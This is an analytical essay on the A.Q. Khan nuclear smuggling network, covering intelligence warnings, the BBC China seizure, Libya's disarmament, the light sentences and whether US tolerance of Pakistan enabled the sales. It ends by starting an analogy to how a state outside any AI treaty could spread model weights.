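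Officials also had several warnings. The ISI reported suspicious activity to President Ishaq Khan in 1989, but he only told A.Q. Khan to be careful. KRL scientists reportedly complained in 1998. Soon after Musharraf took power in 1999, anti-corruption investigators found that A.Q. Khan owned several expensive houses and had $8 million in bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland. The Federation of American Scientists' *A study of the AQ Khan network* quotes Clary's description of the affair as one in which every key to a nuclear weapon lay "outside of state oversight and control". That is accurate for the Libyan order, but Pakistan's leaders had chosen not to use the control they had.

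### Watching or acting

British and American agencies picked up scattered clues through the 1990s that Khan was discussing sales. In early 2000 they realised that the clues were connected. By April, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee was linking him to enrichment equipment for a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By September it was reporting that the network was expanding to mass-produce centrifuge parts, fifteen months before Tahir signed his contract with the Malaysian factory. In March 2002 it described a business that Khan ran through associates in Dubai, with production in Malaysia. The factory's four main shipments to Dubai began that December.

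The agencies therefore knew about the Libyan order early enough to interfere with it, but they waited until October 2003 to act. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later argued that acting on the first scrap of intelligence would have removed only the top of the network and let it grow back. Tobey (2017) accepts this argument in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* and writes that the CIA watched Khan "so closely that he could pose little danger".

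That is too generous, because during those years the network gave Libya weapon design documents and delivered several consignments of Malaysian parts. Corera adds that from 2002 its members were copying centrifuge designs onto CDs in Dubai. The parts did little harm because Libya surrendered them, but the copies are still missing, and an earlier raid might have prevented some of the copying.

The agencies also lacked an easy way to act. Corera describes a vigorous debate between American and British officials, who considered blowing up plants in Malaysia but decided against it. Khan was a national hero in Pakistan. After September 2001, Washington needed Musharraf's help against al-Qaeda and was preoccupied with the approaching war in Iraq. A government could have closed a workshop it suspected, but that would have warned the others.

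Musharraf had meanwhile tried to deal with Khan quietly. ISI officers followed Khan to Dubai in the autumn of 2000. When Musharraf asked him about the trip, Khan complained about the surveillance and went on travelling. In March 2001 Musharraf let Khan's contract at KRL expire and made him a presidential adviser. Pakistani officials have said the reason was corruption, while American congressional researchers reported that Washington had insisted. Khan could still travel. Pakistan may have been reluctant to break up a network that still supplied its own programme. Dawn reported that Mark Fitzpatrick, who edited the IISS study, told reporters in 2007 that the country still depended to some extent on smuggling.

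### The BBC China and Libya's disclosure

Libya approached the British in March 2003, as the Iraq war began, and offered to "clear the air" about its weapons. Steve Kappes of the CIA and a British colleague then met Libyan officials several times. The talks stalled over inspection because Muammar Qadhafi wanted to end his country's isolation without admitting what he had, and President Bush would offer nothing until outsiders could verify disarmament.

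That autumn the agencies learned that the German-owned ship BBC China was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Stopping the ship would alert Khan, so Bush and Tenet first prepared Musharraf. On 25 September, in a New York hotel, Tenet told Musharraf that Khan was betraying his country and laid out drawings that should have been in a vault in Islamabad. Tenet framed the matter as treason because he expected that to matter more in Pakistan than proliferation. Musharraf replied that he would take care of it.

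On 3 October the ship docked at Taranto in southern Italy, with the consent of the German and Italian governments. Officials removed five 40-foot containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts. They missed one crate, which Libya reported when the ship arrived there.

A British officer told the Libyans about the seizure on 7 October. The Libyans said that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment, which may have been true, but they now agreed to let a technical team in. The team got evasive answers on its first visit later that month. Kappes and his colleague confronted the Libyans with more evidence in November. During a second visit in December, Libya admitted to a nuclear weapons programme and acknowledged the design documents from Khan. It announced on 19 December that it would give up its banned weapons.

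Libya had made its offer more than six months before the seizure, but the seizure made partial disclosure impossible. Tobey wrote for the CIA's journal and relied on interviews with former officials, so his account flatters them, but the dates support it. Libya had resisted inspection since April and gave way within days of the seizure.

International inspectors were separately closing in on Khan through Iran. When they first entered the Natanz plant in February 2003, a British inspector, Trevor Edwards, recognised the centrifuges from his work at URENCO nearly thirty years earlier. In August the IAEA confronted Iran with traces of enriched uranium on its equipment. Iran could either admit to enriching uranium or blame its supplier for the traces, and in October it said the machines had come from Pakistan. Khan's sales to Iran would have come out that autumn even without the ship, though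 inspectors would have had much more trouble finding the workshops that supplied Libya.

### The pardon

Musharraf still hesitated to arrest Khan, a national hero. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, called him in January 2004 and warned that Washington would go public within weeks. Musharraf pardoned Khan the day after the televised confession and kept him under house arrest.

The Arms Control Association noted that the pardon did not mention confiscating Khan's money. Asked about it, the State Department's spokesman said he did not think it was for the United States "to sit in judgment". The Congressional Research Service reported in 2005 that the Bush administration had also largely accepted Pakistan's refusal to let American officials question Khan. That year the administration was asking Congress for $698 million in aid to Pakistan. Foreign investigators had to send written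 questions through Pakistani officials, who brought back the answers, though some questions allegedly got no reply.

Pakistan said interviews with Khan would endanger the secrets of its weapons programme. The concern was reasonable, since a competent interrogator would have learned a lot about Pakistan's bomb. But Pakistan could have allowed the IAEA to ask Khan only about suppliers and customers, with a Pakistani officer in the room. Its refusal to do even that suggests it was also protecting people. Khan had some protection of his own. His daughter Dina confirmed in 2006 that relatives abroad had his written version of events, and said they would release it if he were killed or disappeared.

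Khan regained some freedom as Musharraf lost power, and died in October 2021 without any foreign investigator having questioned him. Jaishankar (2021), in *The collective complicity for AQ Khan*, wrote that Khan's death left questions unanswered, which suited people in Pakistan and elsewhere who had enabled him.

The network may have had a fourth customer. Olli Heinonen, who led the IAEA's investigation, told Pollack that some of the network's records matched nothing inspectors had recovered, and that its members used to talk about "the fourth customer". The main suspects were Middle Eastern countries. Inspectors followed a lead to a large building in Syria that resembled the plan for Libya's enrichment plant, but it turned out to be a cotton-spinning factory.

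Pollack's own candidate is India. He argues that only Iran, North Korea and India are known to run centrifuges similar to Pakistan's. Albright and Rietz write that members of the network supplied India's programme, while Corera thinks a few of the businessmen may have done so on the side. This could have happened without Khan's knowledge, and nobody has shown that he sold to India himself. If he did, he can't have been carrying out Pakistani policy.

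### The Tinners and the CIA

The Tinners, the Swiss engineers who supplied and supervised much of the Libyan order, were working for the CIA by the time of the seizure. On 18 June 2003 they signed a $1 million contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company. They also received daily fees, and the agency bought goods they had made for Khan's network but could no longer sell to it.

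It is unclear when this work began. Press reports say Urs Tinner was helping the CIA from 2000 or 2001, which would mean the agency had a source in the Malaysian factory from the start. His father Friedrich told a Swiss court that he had made the first contact himself, and his answers pointed to 2003. Urs did not contradict him. The earlier date would help explain how the agencies knew so much, but it would also mean a CIA source was supervising the manufacture of working centrifuge parts.

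The Bush administration tried to prevent a prosecution by vouching for the family in private and then pressing the Swiss government to treat them leniently. Swiss prosecutors persisted, even after their government had destroyed most of the evidence, and reached a plea bargain in 2012. The three men admitted to knowingly helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme from the late 1990s until June 2003.

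The judges accepted the deal reluctantly. They gave the CIA work little weight as a mitigating circumstance, because the Tinners would not show how much it had contributed and seemed to have acted from fear and a need for money when Tahir was slow to pay. The court heard evidence that the family had received 22.5 million Swiss francs from Tahir, roughly $15 million at the time. Even allowing for their costs, this was several times the value of the Malaysian factory's contract. The judges plainly did not believe the Tinners' claim that they were poor.

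### The sentences

The table draws on Albright and Rietz, who attended the Tinners' trial, and on Breivik and Toft, whose information ends in early 2007.

| Person | Country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Pakistan | Pardon and several years of house arrest |
| KRL staff | Pakistan | Questioning of 11 to 25 people, no prosecutions |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Malaysia | Four years' detention without charge |
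| Urs and Marco Tinner | Switzerland | Prison terms equal to time already spent in custody, just over four years for Urs |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Two years' probation |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Five and a half years, of which he served about two |
| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Terms of up to 18 years, commuted in practice to five conditional years, mostly under house arrest |
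| Johan Meyer | South Africa | Six days in custody, then all charges dropped |
| Henk Slebos | Netherlands | Four months and a fine, for exports to Pakistan |
| Rainer Vollmerich | Germany | Just over seven years, for exports to Pakistan |

Prosecutors never charged most of the others, including the directors of the Malaysian factory. Urs Tinner spent longer in prison than almost anyone else in the network, although he had helped bring it down.

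Prosecutors had to prove that a supplier knew what his parts were for, and he could always say he thought they were for an oil company. Much of the best evidence was intelligence that governments would not release in court. Governments also gave each other little help. Germany asked Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Malaysia and South Africa for assistance in the Lerch case and for a long time heard nothing, and his first trial collapsed. The United States gave the Swiss no legal assistance. Some defendants had also negotiated their way out of prosecution by informing on others, as Meyer apparently did.

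Albright and Rietz still think that the Tinner case sends "a strong message of deterrence". That is hard to accept, since they also write that most of the alleged criminals hardly suffered adequate punishment. A businessman who saw the outcomes in the table might well still accept a contract worth millions.

### New rules after 2004

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, requires every UN member to ban private individuals and companies from acquiring or trafficking in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control the export, transit and brokering of related goods. The International Peace Institute lists the resolution among the measures that followed the network's discovery, though Bush had called for such a resolution in September 2003, before the scandal broke.

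This closed an important gap in the NPT, whose export rules bind only its members. Pakistan, India and Israel have to obey the resolution, and Pakistan voted for it as a temporary member of the Council. But each government writes and enforces its own law. The resolution's main prohibitions also concern people acting without a state's lawful authority. They would cover Khan if he was a rogue, but a government that approved such sales could argue that they did not apply.

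The Proliferation Security Initiative, which Bush launched in May 2003, is a less formal arrangement among governments willing to stop and search suspicious cargoes under their existing laws. Kappes credited it with getting the BBC China into port. Germany and Italy could have cooperated without it, but an agreed procedure probably made it easier to ask for their help. Searching ships would not have stopped the drawings that Khan's associates copied onto discs.

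In September 2004 Pakistan passed an export control law covering goods and technology for nuclear and biological weapons and their delivery systems. The law also applies to Pakistanis abroad, so on paper a Pakistani engineer who repeated Khan's work in Dubai could now face up to 14 years in prison.

The law matters less than who supervises the laboratories. Musharraf had created a National Command Authority in 2000, with an army-run secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, to oversee the nuclear programme. This ended KRL's independence and probably did more than anything else to prevent a repetition, but it did not stop the Libyan order because the work had already moved abroad. The new system also did not immediately control everyone who knew nuclear secrets. Corera notes that Pakistani nuclear scientists unconnected with Khan met Osama bin Laden in Kabul shortly before the September 2001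 attacks.

### Pakistani transfers since 2004

Nobody has publicly documented a Pakistani sale of centrifuges or weapon designs since Khan's confession. That is encouraging, but the last such trade ran for well over a decade before the public learned of it.

Some of Khan's former partners may have kept trading without him. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* cites an assessment by an unnamed European intelligence agency that remnants of the network were still active after 2004. According to a 2010 Carnegie Endowment summary of his talk, Albright warned that mid-level members were poorly monitored and could resume operations. Neither source identifies a sale by the Pakistani state.

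The evidence of illicit purchases for Pakistan is firmer. In September 2004 Asher Karni, an Israeli arms dealer in South Africa, pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports of American equipment to Pakistan, including high-speed switches that can be used in nuclear weapons. His customer had long-standing ties to Pakistan's military and nuclear establishment. Khan also began by buying for Pakistan, so a surviving purchasing network is some cause for concern even if it exports nothing.

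People most often name Saudi Arabia as a future recipient. Breivik and Toft cite an Israeli analyst who claimed that Pakistan and Saudi Arabia agreed in 2003 to exchange Pakistani nuclear weapons for oil. Saudi money reportedly helped pay for Pakistan's programme, and the Saudi defence minister toured Kahuta in 1999. More than twenty years later, there is no public proof that Pakistan has sent the kingdom a weapon, a design or a centrifuge.

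The claims resurfaced in September 2025, when Pakistan and Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, gave conflicting signals about whether the agreement covered nuclear weapons. Even if it does, a promise to defend Saudi Arabia with weapons that stay under Pakistani control would resemble the guarantees the United States gives its allies. It would not be an onward transfer, because Saudi Arabia would not gain the ability to make or use a bomb of its own.

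## Whether tolerating Pakistan caused the spread

Khan's own government could have stopped him at several points and did not. Whether Washington shares the blame depends on what would have happened if it had treated Pakistan differently. US toleration of the programme caused harm only if Khan's sales helped the buyers and happened because Pakistan was outside the NPT, and if a tougher policy would probably have prevented some of them.

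The sales helped, probably saving Iran two to five years and North Korea about as long, though Libya got little for its money. Albright and Hinderstein (2005) judge it unlikely that Iran could have enriched uranium with centrifuges at all without the network. That may be too strong, since Iran later developed better centrifuges itself. But saving even a few years matters if it brings a plant into operation before diplomacy can stop it. The causes of the sales are much more contested than their effects.

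### What Washington was doing at the time of each deal

If American tolerance of Pakistan encouraged the sales, most of them should have come when the United States was most tolerant. The table compares the dates of the sales with changes in American policy. The sale dates for Libya come from the IAEA, most of the others from Laufer, and the policy changes from the Congressional Research Service.

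| Date | Offer or delivery | American policy towards Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 | Khan offers Libya centrifuge technology, which it declines | Waiver in force, aid flowing |
| 1987 | Iran makes its first purchase | Waiver in force until September, aid flowing |
| 1989 to 1991 | Parts go to Iran, and Libya agrees to buy P-1 technology | Aid until October 1990, then a cut-off |
| Late 1990 | Khan reportedly offers Iraq a bomb design and enrichment help | Cut-off just beginning |
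| 1994 or 1995 | Used centrifuges go to Iran | Cut-off |
| 1997 | Libya receives 20 centrifuges and parts for 200, and transfers to North Korea probably begin | Cut-off |
| September 2000 | Libya receives two P-2s, then orders thousands | Cut-off, with some sanctions eased |
| Late 2001 or early 2002 | Libya receives weapon design documents | Alliance renewed, aid returning |
| From December 2002 | P-2 parts reach Libya in large quantities | Alliance and aid |

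Khan made his first known offers while Pakistan was receiving American aid, but his business grew mainly after the aid stopped. During the cut-off, Libya received its first centrifuges and placed its huge order, and North Korea probably received its first centrifuges too. Most of the parts for Libya's order arrived after Pakistan had become an American ally again. The return of aid did not cause those shipments, because Libya had already placed the order and factories outside Pakistan did most of the manufacturing.

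These dates fit the argument that punishment made things worse. Perkovich (2006), in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?*, writes that the sanctions of 1990 came too late, because Pakistan had been able to build a basic weapon since 1987. He thinks the sanctions also destroyed Pakistanis' remaining respect for non-proliferation rules, which Washington had ignored until it no longer needed Pakistan. In his view, officials who despised the rules were unlikely to "lose sleep" over Khan breaking them.

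Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist who studies nuclear exports, gives a strategic reason to expect the same result. A state that depends on a superpower for protection has more to lose by selling sensitive technology, and Pakistan's dependence mostly ended in 1990. In a passage quoted in Good Authority's *Why do states share nuclear secrets*, Kroenig advises policymakers to "beware of the end of security alliances".

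Lack of money probably mattered less, except in the North Korean deal. The Congressional Research Service puts American aid in the 1980s at about $600 million a year. Libya reportedly paid the network $100 million or somewhat more in all, much of it to foreigners. Even if Khan had given the treasury $100 million, that would have replaced only about two months of the lost aid. North Korea, however, had missiles that Pakistan's army wanted, and Pakistan could pay for them with centrifuges when it was short of foreign currency in 1996.

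Resentment and poverty cannot explain the offers of 1984 and 1987, because Khan and his partners made them while Pakistan was receiving American money and F-16s. The later cut-off of American aid also punished Pakistan for having a bomb rather than for exporting nuclear technology, and it left Washington with little to withdraw in response to centrifuge exports.

Washington made little effort to add a separate penalty. A former Defense Department official wrote in The Washington Times (2006) that in the 1990s his office often asked the State Department to complain to Pakistan about Khan, and that the requests "repeatedly fell on deaf ears". His office was mainly watching Khan's purchases for Pakistan, so this is weak evidence about exports. But the CIA's regular unclassified reports to Congress, which began in 1997, never listed Pakistan among the key suppliers of weapons technology, according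 to the Congressional Research Service. They described it mainly as a buyer, and first mentioned it as a potential new supplier in the report for the period ending in June 2000. They did not name Khan until after his confession.

The 1990s are therefore a poor test of a tough policy against passing on nuclear technology, because Washington was punishing Pakistan for its own weapons while doing little about its exports.

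### The argument that toleration was to blame

Leonard Weiss makes the fullest case against toleration in *Turning a Blind Eye Again?*, published by the Arms Control Association. Weiss was staff director of Senator Glenn's committee and helped write the 1978 US non-proliferation law. He writes that American intelligence had tracked Khan for more than two decades, but Washington made little attempt to break up his network because it wanted short-term gains from Pakistan. In his view, setting non-proliferation aside for other goals "will almost certainly result in proliferation".

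Weiss has good evidence that officials ignored warnings. In speeches and articles in the 1980s, Glenn predicted that Pakistani weapons technology would reach the Middle East, particularly Iran. This was a better forecast than the CIA's in 1979, which named Saudi Arabia, Libya and Iraq. Zia reportedly told an interviewer in 1986 that when Pakistan acquired the technology, "the Islamic world will possess it with us". He may have said this to please an audience, but he had promised Reagan not to share the technology.

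Washington also left many suppliers alone. In the late 1970s and 1980s, it sent Turkey dozens of protests about electrical parts going to Pakistan. But according to Weiss, it would not officially acknowledge Turkey's role, because the law would then have required it to cut off military aid to a NATO ally. Turkish workshops later made motors and electrical equipment for Libya's centrifuges. Weiss finds little evidence that Washington shut down any of Khan's suppliers, even when it finally punished Pakistan in 1990.

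By 1987 Khan had also seen Pakistan break its promises on weapons work and enrichment and still receive American aid. Nobody knows whether this influenced him, but he could reasonably have expected that selling a few old centrifuges would not bring his country serious penalties either.

But toleration did not create the programme. Khan's laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978, a year before Washington announced its first aid cut-off over enrichment and more than three years before the waiver. The designs and supplier contacts were already in Pakistan by then. American money may have freed funds to expand the plant, and American restraint certainly spared the programme some trouble. Khan would still have had centrifuges to sell unless a tougher policy had closed Kahuta altogether.

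### What NPT membership would have changed

The technology passed through NPT members at almost every stage. Khan took the designs from a consortium run by the Netherlands, West Germany and Britain. All three had signed the treaty, though the Dutch and the West Germans ratified it only in May 1975, while Khan was still at FDO. Companies in a dozen member states later made or shipped parts for Libya. Iran, Libya and North Korea all belonged to the treaty when they made their first deals with the network.

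Their membership did not stop them from cheating. Between 1984 and 1990, according to the IAEA, Libya secretly made several dozen small uranium targets, irradiated them in its research reactor at Tajura and processed some of them, separating a small amount of plutonium. Inspectors knew about the reactor, which was one of only two installations in the programme that Libya had declared in 1980, but Libya did not report these forbidden experiments until it gave up its weapons programme.

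The Congressional Research Service observes that Pakistan, as a non-member of the NPT, was not bound by the treaty's ban on nuclear-weapon states transferring weapons technology. The ban would not have covered Pakistan as a non-nuclear-weapon member either, so this exemption matters less than it appears to. As such a member, Pakistan could even have sold centrifuges to Iran legally, provided that safeguards covered the uranium going into them.

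Inspectors at Kahuta would have made it much harder for Pakistan to produce bomb material there. They would have done less to stop exports, because their job was to account for uranium, and discarded centrifuge rotors contain none. They might have noticed when KRL removed its P-1 centrifuges and asked where they had gone, but the safeguards of the 1980s gave inspectors little power to follow up. The Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access, dates from 1997, and a state has to accept it separately.

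Membership alone would therefore not have closed the route. It also would not have protected against theft by individuals, since Khan first took centrifuge secrets from the Netherlands and German experts later took them to Iraq.

Still, the complete machines and proven manuals came from KRL. Khan could remove them because nobody inspected his cargo, an exemption that existed because Pakistan was buying equipment for a secret plant. If Pakistan had joined the treaty and opened Kahuta to inspectors, it would have had much less reason to give one laboratory such privileges. This is the most convincing link between holdout status and the sales, though it also depends on how Pakistan chose to run the laboratory.

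### How other holdouts behaved

Israel and India also built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, but neither is known to have sold enrichment plants or weapon designs. Israel's most troubling dealings were with South Africa, which stayed out of the NPT until 1991. The two countries cooperated on missiles, and in the 1970s Israel reportedly traded tritium, a form of hydrogen that can boost a weapon's yield, for South African uranium. South Africa enriched the uranium for its six weapons with its own process, so it probably could have built them without Israel.

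India's record is better than Pakistan's, but not perfect. In 2004 the United States imposed sanctions on two former heads of India's nuclear power company for allegedly helping Iran. India denied the charge, and the United States later lifted the sanctions on one of them.

India may have behaved better partly because it had an easier start. Clary, writing for the Acronym Institute, says that lax export controls had "subsidised" India's programme, and that supplier states tightened them after India's 1974 test. Canada cut off fuel for Pakistan's power reactor at Karachi soon after the test. Pakistan faced stricter rules because of India's test, and it built a large smuggling operation to get around them. Israel had not needed one either, because France built it a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona.

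This comparison suggests that denying Pakistan technology was not enough. Tighter controls slowed its programme, but by evading them, smugglers gained the skills they later used to supply Libya. Governments could reasonably accept that risk to delay Pakistan's bomb, but they needed to keep watching the smugglers after Pakistan had what it wanted.

### China's help to Pakistan

China's exports did far more damage than Israel's or India's. China had tested a bomb in 1964, early enough for the NPT to class it as a nuclear-weapon state, but it did not join until 1992. According to Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), China gave Pakistan its most sensitive help between 1981 and 1986. China supplied highly enriched uranium, a weapon design and enrichment technology, and its technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working.

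In *Parsing the Hype* (2010), the Carnegie Endowment's summary of a discussion between Kroenig and Albright, Kroenig says China helped Pakistan because it was concerned about Indian power. The Soviet Union had earlier given China the designs and key parts of an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant between 1958 and 1960, when Moscow wanted to limit the American role in Asia.

Washington knew about at least some of the Chinese help. In June 1982 a CIA note described new evidence of a "significant" Chinese role in Pakistan's weapon design work, according to the Wilson Center. Two years earlier Deng Xiaoping had told Harold Brown that China opposed Pakistan's nuclear programme, but advised the Americans not to mention it to the Pakistanis. The United States wanted help from both China and Pakistan against the Soviet Union, so it had two reasons to keep quiet.

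Khan later passed the Chinese weapon design to Libya. Without it, Pakistan would probably have had more trouble developing its own bomb, and Khan would have had no proven warhead design to offer. But the centrifuges did not depend on China, since Pakistan had enriched uranium before the main Chinese help arrived.

Joining the NPT did not immediately change China's behaviour. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Khan's laboratory about 5,000 ring magnets, which centrifuges use in their upper bearings. The United States threatened sanctions, and in 1996 China promised not to help nuclear plants that lacked safeguards. In the article that Good Authority quotes, Kroenig notes that China's sensitive exports later declined. NPT membership may have made the 1996 promise easier to demand, but American pressure probably did more to produce it.

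### What research on nuclear exports adds

Pakistan, Israel, India and China are too few cases to show whether states outside the treaty are more dangerous suppliers. Kroenig compiled a larger set. He counts a country as receiving "sensitive nuclear assistance" if another state helps it design or build a weapon, gives it a significant amount of bomb material, or helps it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. He does not count missiles, ordinary reactors or scientific exchanges.

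His list has twelve recipients, ten of which began receiving help after the NPT came into force in 1970. France, China and Pakistan, all then outside the treaty, were the first suppliers to eight of the ten: Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. The other two got their help from treaty members, Iraq from Italy and Brazil from West Germany. India and Israel do not appear as suppliers.

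The count exaggerates the danger from holdouts, because some of these deals would have been legal for a treaty member. Japan is the clearest example, since it used its French reprocessing technology under safeguards. Pakistan's entry for 1974 is a French plant that France later refused to deliver. Even so, countries outside the treaty made up a small share of those with advanced nuclear industries but a large share of Kroenig's suppliers. This is moderate evidence that being outside the treaty mattered, though these countries may have stayed out because they wanted to avoid restrictions.

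Kroenig also tests whether sensitive assistance leads to weapons, using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. His main model estimates each country's risk of acquiring a bomb in a given year. The coefficient for sensitive assistance is 2.093, which multiplies that risk by *e*<sup>2.093</sup>, or about 8.1, and he reports this as a 711 per cent increase.

This figure is much less precise than it looks, because only nine countries acquired weapons in the period and only three of those, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received such help. The model's standard error of 0.641 implies a 95 per cent range from roughly 2 to 28 times the risk. When Kroenig limits the comparison to 18 countries with active weapons programmes, the estimate falls to about 4.4 times, with a range from just above 1 to 17.

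Countries that badly want a bomb are also more likely to look for help. Kroenig tries to allow for this by comparing recipients with similar countries that got no help, and finds an even larger effect. But he matches them on factors such as income, alliances and rivalries, and cannot directly measure how determined their leaders were. Eight of his twelve recipients still have no nuclear weapons. North Korea does, but its first test used plutonium it had made without Khan's help.

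Montgomery objects that recipients without tacit knowledge still struggle. Kroenig acknowledges the objection but answers that foreign technicians can bring this knowledge with them, as the Chinese did in Pakistan. That helps explain why the same kind of assistance achieved so much in Pakistan and so little in Libya, where Khan's network sent machines and drawings but few people who could run a plant.

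Kroenig's explanation of why states export nuclear technology bears more directly on toleration. Kroenig (2010) argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that a nuclear-armed country mainly threatens states strong enough to invade it, because it can deter them from invading. A state is therefore more likely to help a country it could not invade anyway, especially if they share an enemy, and less likely to help if it relies on a superpower's protection. He finds that economic motives explain little. The abstract of his earlier article, also titled *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), reports the same about economic motives from his statistical results.

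Some of Pakistan's behaviour fits a strategic explanation for its nuclear exports. According to the Carnegie Endowment summary, General Beg has claimed that Pakistan wanted to limit American influence by strengthening America's enemies. These exports also grew after Pakistan's alliance with the United States ended. The trade with North Korea fits less well because Pakistan got missiles and saved foreign currency, which suggests an economic motive as well as a military one.

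The theory also assumes that a state made the decision. Clary disputes this in the thesis that Dawn summarises. He found no proof that Pakistan's government knew of the transfers, and thought the dangers to it "too great, the benefits too small". If he is right, Kroenig's strategic calculation cannot explain the sales, because Khan made them and did not bear the risks to Pakistan. Clary probably goes too far about North Korea, because Pakistani officials seem to have had a good idea of that exchange, but he is persuasive about Libya. In Libya's case, an American threat against Pakistan would have worked only by making Pakistan's leaders control Khan.

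Fuhrmann finds in *Spreading Temptation* that even civilian nuclear help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, makes nuclear weapons more likely to spread, even though suppliers don't intend it. Article IV of the NPT encourages this kind of help. If Fuhrmann is right, holdouts are only part of the problem, because NPT members can also contribute to the spread of weapons while following all the treaty's rules.

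### What tougher policies might have prevented

Washington's toughest option short of military action was to keep up heavy sanctions from 1979 on. Perkovich finds no single decision that would have made Pakistan give up the bomb. He traces Bhutto's interest to October 1964, when Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy commission, said on the radio that a country could build fifty atomic bombs for $21 million. Bhutto made his remark about eating grass the next year, long before India's first nuclear test.

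The United States had also offered conventional arms. In 1976 the Ford administration proposed to sell Pakistan A-7 attack aircraft, eventually 110 of them, if Pakistan gave up the reprocessing plant it was buying from France. Pakistan kept the contract until France withdrew. State Department analysts wrote in March 1981 that "Pakistan will not give up this program".

Perkovich leaves open whether steady pressure on several fronts might have worked. Nobody can rule it out because, as the Wilson Center notes, the Reagan administration never seriously considered sanctions like those Washington later used against Iran and North Korea. North Korea's example is discouraging, since it expanded its arsenal under such sanctions. Sanctions on Pakistan would probably have delayed its programme without ending it, and might have brought on sooner the isolation that accompanied Khan's later sales.

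A verified limit on enrichment would have been a smaller demand, since Pakistan could have kept Kahuta if it stayed below 5 per cent and let inspectors check. If Zia had accepted in 1984, Pakistan might not have had a uranium bomb by 1987. But Khan had already approached Libya, and a plant making reactor fuel uses the same centrifuges as one making bomb material. To stop exports, the limit would also have needed a count of KRL's centrifuges, including those it was replacing, and some check on its cargo. Washington did not ask for either. Zia would probably have refused, but Washington would have lost little by asking, and the request would have shown Pakistan that the no-transfer condition covered centrifuges.

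Arresting Khan would have had the greatest effect in 1975. He had met Bhutto in December 1974, so Pakistan already wanted an enrichment plant, and its embassy was asking for inverters the following summer. But Pakistan would have lost the man who knew both the designs and the suppliers. It might then have relied on plutonium, which would have taken longer once France cancelled the reprocessing plant. A reactor and a reprocessing plant would also have been much harder to sell abroad than centrifuges. Unless Lubbers was right about the CIA, however, the Dutch were responsible for missing this opportunity, and they missed it before American toleration began.

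By the 1980s, arresting Khan would have achieved less. Dutch police might have caught him on a visit, and his arrest would probably have prevented some later deals. But he was not at the Dubai meeting where Iran made its first purchase, and his European partners could sell without him. According to the Carnegie Endowment, his associate Gotthard Lerch tried to sell centrifuge designs to South Africa in 1989 and failed only because the South African government thought the price was too high.

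Washington's best chance to limit exports was probably in 1989 and 1990, when it was still giving Pakistan hundreds of millions of dollars a year and the president's yearly certification set a deadline. General Beg was reportedly threatening to share nuclear technology with Iran. The Americans concentrated on Pakistan's finished bomb cores. They could instead have asked Pakistan to replace Khan, account for KRL's discarded centrifuges and let customs officers inspect its shipments. Pakistan could have met all these demands without giving up any weapons.

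Pakistan might still have refused American demands, or agreed to them and cheated. Beg wanted closer ties with Iran, Khan was popular, and American intelligence on exports was limited. Congress might also have objected to continued aid for a country with a bomb. But Washington would have made the demands before Libya received centrifuges, and probably before North Korea did, while it still had something to withdraw.

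Pakistan was slow to act against Khan. The Arms Control Association reports that the ISI searched a plane Khan had chartered to North Korea and found nothing, and Musharraf did not remove him from KRL until 2001. Jon Wolfsthal of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in January 2004 that Pakistan had still felt "no significant U.S. pressure" to control its nuclear experts, because Washington valued its help against terrorism more.

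The United States could also have put more pressure on Dubai. According to the Carnegie Endowment summary, the United Arab Emirates created its first export controls after it risked needing licences for many more American goods. Washington could have made the same threat in the 1990s without needing Pakistan's agreement or losing its help over Afghanistan. The network might have moved to another port, but it would have lost its main office, its warehouses and the false customers that hid Libya's name.

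### How much toleration contributed

The argument that tolerating Pakistan caused the spread is weakest for Iran's first purchase. By 1987 Khan had the centrifuges and his partners had the contacts to sell them, and Washington had no clear warning of the sale. A tougher policy could have prevented it only by stopping Pakistan's enrichment programme several years earlier, which it was unlikely to do.

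The argument that tolerating Pakistan caused the spread is stronger for North Korea. American officials discussed nuclear transfers with Nawaz Sharif in the late 1990s, but he made no promise about sharing technology short of a weapon. The centrifuges came from a laboratory under Pakistani control, so Pakistan's leaders could have ordered it not to send them. But the army wanted North Korea's missiles, and the United States had little aid left to offer or withdraw.

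Libya is the critics' best case. Most of what it bought came after agencies had begun to suspect Khan of exporting, and much of it passed through countries that Washington could influence. Earlier pressure on Dubai and the European suppliers, together with Khan's removal before 1997, would probably have stopped Libya's large order or made it much smaller. But Libya gained the least of Khan's customers, so preventing the sale would have mattered mainly because of the weapon designs, copies of which are still missing.

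Accepting Pakistan's bomb therefore probably did not cause the sales. Washington's greater mistake was treating that acceptance as a reason not to police exports. It had set a no-transfer condition in 1982, so its officials understood the difference between accepting the bomb and allowing exports, but they never built a way to detect a breach or a penalty that would still apply after American aid ended.

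## How an AI holdout could pass on model weights and know-how

Khan sold mostly hardware, which had to be manufactured and shipped, while an AI holdout would mainly pass on files and skills. No treaty yet restricts the development or sharing of advanced AI, so no state can be a holdout from one, and any account of how a holdout might spread the technology is a projection. The evidence has to come from how models, researchers and chips cross borders today. Much of it concerns China, which breaks no AI treaty by letting its companies publish their models.

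Technology could leave a holdout through six main channels. They differ in how easily the supplier can make another copy and how much an outsider would notice.

| Channel | What moves | Cost of another copy | What the recipient still needs | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Weights, usually with code to run them | Almost nothing | Chips | The release and download counts, but not most uses |
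| Private transfer or theft | Weights | Almost nothing | Chips and code | Perhaps unusual traffic at the source |
| Paid access | Answers, but not weights | Chip time for every answer | Money and a connection | Payments and traffic, but not the requests |
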